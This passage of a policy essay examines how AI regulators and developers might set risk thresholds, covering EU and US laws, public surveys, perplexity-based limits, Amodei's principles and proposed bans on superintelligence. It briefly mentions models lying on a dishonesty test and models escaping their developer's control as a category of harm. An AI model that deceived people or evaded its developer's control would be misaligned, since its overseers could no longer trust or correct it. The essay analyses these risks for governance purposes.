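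Most companies still had trouble measuring it when the institute compared their 2025 frameworks with the Code. Most of the thresholds were descriptions in words. Anthropic admitted that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for some weapons-related abilities, and kept a more detailed list that it shared only with selected organisations. xAI set numerical limits. Its models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. A model that lied on 49 percent of the test's questions would meet the second limit, so a measurable threshold can still be very weak.

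Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore overrule a developer that calls its own risk acceptable. But the Act sets no numerical threshold that would settle such a dispute, so much depends on how the Commission uses these powers in its first cases.

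### American laws and the White House accord

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The similar figures in OpenAI's second framework come from this definition. The law does not set how likely a catastrophe must be before a developer has to withhold a model, so a developer that wrote a lenient framework and followed it would face little risk of penalty.

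New York came closer to setting a limit. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. "Unreasonable" has no numerical threshold either, but courts have plenty of experience applying the word to negligent doctors and drivers. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

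An Illinois law from August 2025 bans anyone in the state from offering therapy through an AI system in place of a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000. The law sets no risk threshold, so the ban would apply even to a company that proved its chatbot safer than the average therapist.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. News reports about the accord mention no level of risk at which a company would have to hold back a model. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that the public could be in danger if even one company broke its promises.

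### Can surveys supply the number?

If legislators won't choose a number, they could perhaps ask the public for one, though the best-known polls on AI don't cover how much risk people would accept.

In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, about 64 percent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Taken literally, "proven safe" means zero risk, a standard no car or medicine meets. Some respondents probably meant it literally and others only wanted serious testing, but the results don't show how many meant each. The institute also campaigns for limits on superintelligence, so it had an interest in the answer.

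In Gallup's 2025 survey of roughly 3,000 American adults, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9 percent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. This is good evidence that most Americans would give up some speed for some safety, but a regulator can't infer from it whether they would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster or only a 1 in a million chance.

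Newman and colleagues cite a survey with a similar gap, in which AI experts judged whether to have a limit on risk but not where to put it. They rated thresholds for intolerable risk among the best measures against systemic risks, and some added that such thresholds might work only if legitimate third parties set them.

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 participants. It asked them how likely they thought various outcomes were, not how much risk they would tolerate. Their answers also seemed to depend on the wording. One group gave a median chance of 5 percent that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Another group gave a median chance of 10 percent that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be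 more likely. Naming a cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

Wording also affects what people accept. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the programme with a certain outcome was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when the same outcome was described as letting 400 people die.

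A question about AI could be worded in many ways. A chance of 1 in 10,000 per year sounds much smaller than 1 percent per century, though the two are about equal. The question could also mention or omit benefits such as new medicines, and Fischhoff's participants accepted more risk from activities they considered beneficial. A pollster could reduce the problem by asking the question in several forms and reporting the range of answers. If people rejected a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year in every form, that result would be useful to a legislature even if the answers at 1 in a million were inconsistent.

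### Where the limit is zero

Lawmakers find it easier to ban a practice completely than to set a numerical safety threshold. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned several uses of AI. One is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated parts of life. Another is collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. From 2 December 2026, the EU also bans AI-generated intimate imagery of people who haven't consented and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

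These bans mostly depend on what people do with an AI system, not on how often it fails. A perfectly accurate social scoring system would still let a government refuse someone a flat because of what they posted online, which is what the legislators objected to. Better technology would, if anything, make this worse. Finding software flaws is different because defenders also benefit from it and the danger is a matter of probability, so nobody would want to ban it completely.

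The two kinds of rule are not fully separate. The EU bans manipulative AI techniques only when they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, so someone has to judge the risk. The EU also lets police use live facial recognition in public for a few serious purposes, such as looking for a kidnapping victim.

Banning a practice also doesn't eliminate it. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that an image model can't tell whether the person in a picture has consented. The developer of a general image generator can try to block all realistic nudity, which turns away some legitimate users, or accept that some forbidden pictures will get through. Even the stricter filter will miss some, so a regulator that investigates the developer will still have to decide how many failures are tolerable.

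In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or a romantic partner, unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging things like self-harm. He feared the bill could amount to a total ban for minors. He was probably right, since no amount of testing could show that a chatbot will never say something harmful to a teenager.

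Newsom signed a weaker bill, SB 243, instead. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to take steps to keep sexual content from users they know to be minors. They must also remind those minors every three hours that they should take a break and that they aren't talking to a person. The company Character.AI went further on its own in November 2025 by ending open-ended chats for users under 18.

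An age limit is crude because it treats a 17-year-old like a seven-year-old, but a company can roughly check someone's age and can't measure how vulnerable they are. A ban based on age or use can be sensible when there is no good estimate of the risk and the people it covers don't lose much.

### Common limits based on perplexity

Between 22 and 30 November 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed several ways to limit the most capable models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested that developers measure their progress on a shared scale, preferably log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree on a limit and promise not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

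Pachocki expects new abilities to appear in the range from 0.70 to 0.68, but he hasn't proposed that range as a limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he set no first limit and no date. According to Reuters, as cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he also doesn't specify the safety milestone that developers would have to reach first, how to measure it or who would verify it.

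The scale also makes it hard to compare companies' models. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and log-perplexity is the average error per token. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens than OpenAI does, which makes each one easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, each with a total error of 1,000 units. If one company splits the text into 1,300 tokens, its model scores about 0.77. If the other splits it into 1,700, its model scores about 0.59 and seems to have passed the danger zone long ago. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct, which is true, since companies could measure the error per character instead. Davidmanheim objects that a company seeking a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave others to explain why the rule needs adjusting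 to be fair.

A more serious weakness is that the score covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's published scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all the improvement between them came from later training and step-by-step reasoning. An agreement among developers in 2023 to stop just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed almost everything they built in the next three years.

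The steps on the scale aren't equal either. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows what the lowest possible score is. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger jumps in ability as models approach that lowest score. Evenly spaced limits would therefore become looser as models became more dangerous.

Mowshowitz still considers perplexity a useful measure and wants other companies to publish their scores. That seems reasonable. People could use the scores to see a jump in ability coming, which they can't do with a test for known dangers, but the scores alone are a poor basis for a limit.

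In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman add a limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, even if it is perfectly aligned. They argue that people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. The limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They don't say where it should start, who would enforce the limits, or how to compare a model and a person with different strengths, such as proving theorems and running a shop. They admit that interpreting the standards will require "some degree of judgment".

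### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI can never be zero but that the right choices can make them "very small". He doesn't give a figure in that passage. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but complains that Amodei asserts the claim about future systems without arguing for it.

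Amodei wants Congress to legislate. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes his five principles. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government agencies or approved third parties would test the models, and officials could block one that posed a risk society could not accept. Independent evaluators would get access similar to employees'. Officials could also stop the training or use of a model that reached a certain level of ability without matching safeguards.

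Under his remaining principle, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. This is his only prominent number. The wait, which an agency could extend, would keep AI systems from improving each other faster than people can study them. He compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version, during which it may still use the model for safety work.

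A waiting period is easy to check, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability. It would also be a real sacrifice if, as Amodei thinks, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But it only limits speed, and a developer could wait 90 days, learn nothing and carry on. Amodei doesn't specify the more important thresholds. InfoCom's summary refers only to "certain" limits on capability, and somebody still has to decide, on society's behalf, what is "unacceptable to society".

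An earlier draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico obtained in October 2026, was more specific. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the details. The government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

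These are the same figures as California's, and they also describe the size of the harm but not its likelihood. The "imminent" condition could also be very hard to meet. If terrorists need several years to build a weapon with a model's help, the harm may be foreseeable at release but not imminent. Regulators would have to wait until it was imminent, and by then the terrorists would already have the help they needed.

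The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws, whereas Amodei's essay asks for a federal minimum that states may exceed. He wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed every rule. That liability would help with small and medium-sized disasters, but less with the $5 trillion one, which no company could pay for.

| Proposal | Threshold it names | What it leaves blank |
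|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | None yet, but limits would rest partly on log-perplexity | The first limit, the safety milestone, who verifies it |
| Altman and Brockman | None yet, but monitorability would decide who may pass the first level | The levels, how far AI may exceed people, who enforces the limits |
| Amodei | A wait of 60 to 90 days | The capability levels, what risk society cannot accept |
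| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The likelihood at which a risk counts |

### Calls for a ban

Some politicians want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, instead of setting conditions for it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw it permanently. Casar described the bill as a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Signatories of a public statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 wanted a prohibition only until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

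The statement has a sort of acceptance criterion, although it gives no figure for "broad" or "strong". It also puts the burden of proof on the developers and gives the public a veto, which none of the companies' proposals does. A law based on Casar's summary would be hard to enforce, because an official would have to recognise a system that is too powerful to control before anybody had built it. The law would therefore need a substitute, such as a limit on computing power or on a measured ability, which would have the same weaknesses as any other capability threshold.

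Opponents of a ban think it would fail. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. Amodei thinks a halt would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks developers don't know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume after a pause, and are unlikely to find a way soon. If he is right, a temporary limit that ends only when developers prove their safeguards work could last almost as long as a ban. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI can't be built safely, and OpenAI's leaders say they would rather do without superintelligence than lose human control over the future. But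 they don't say in those statements how long a company should wait for the evidence before giving up.
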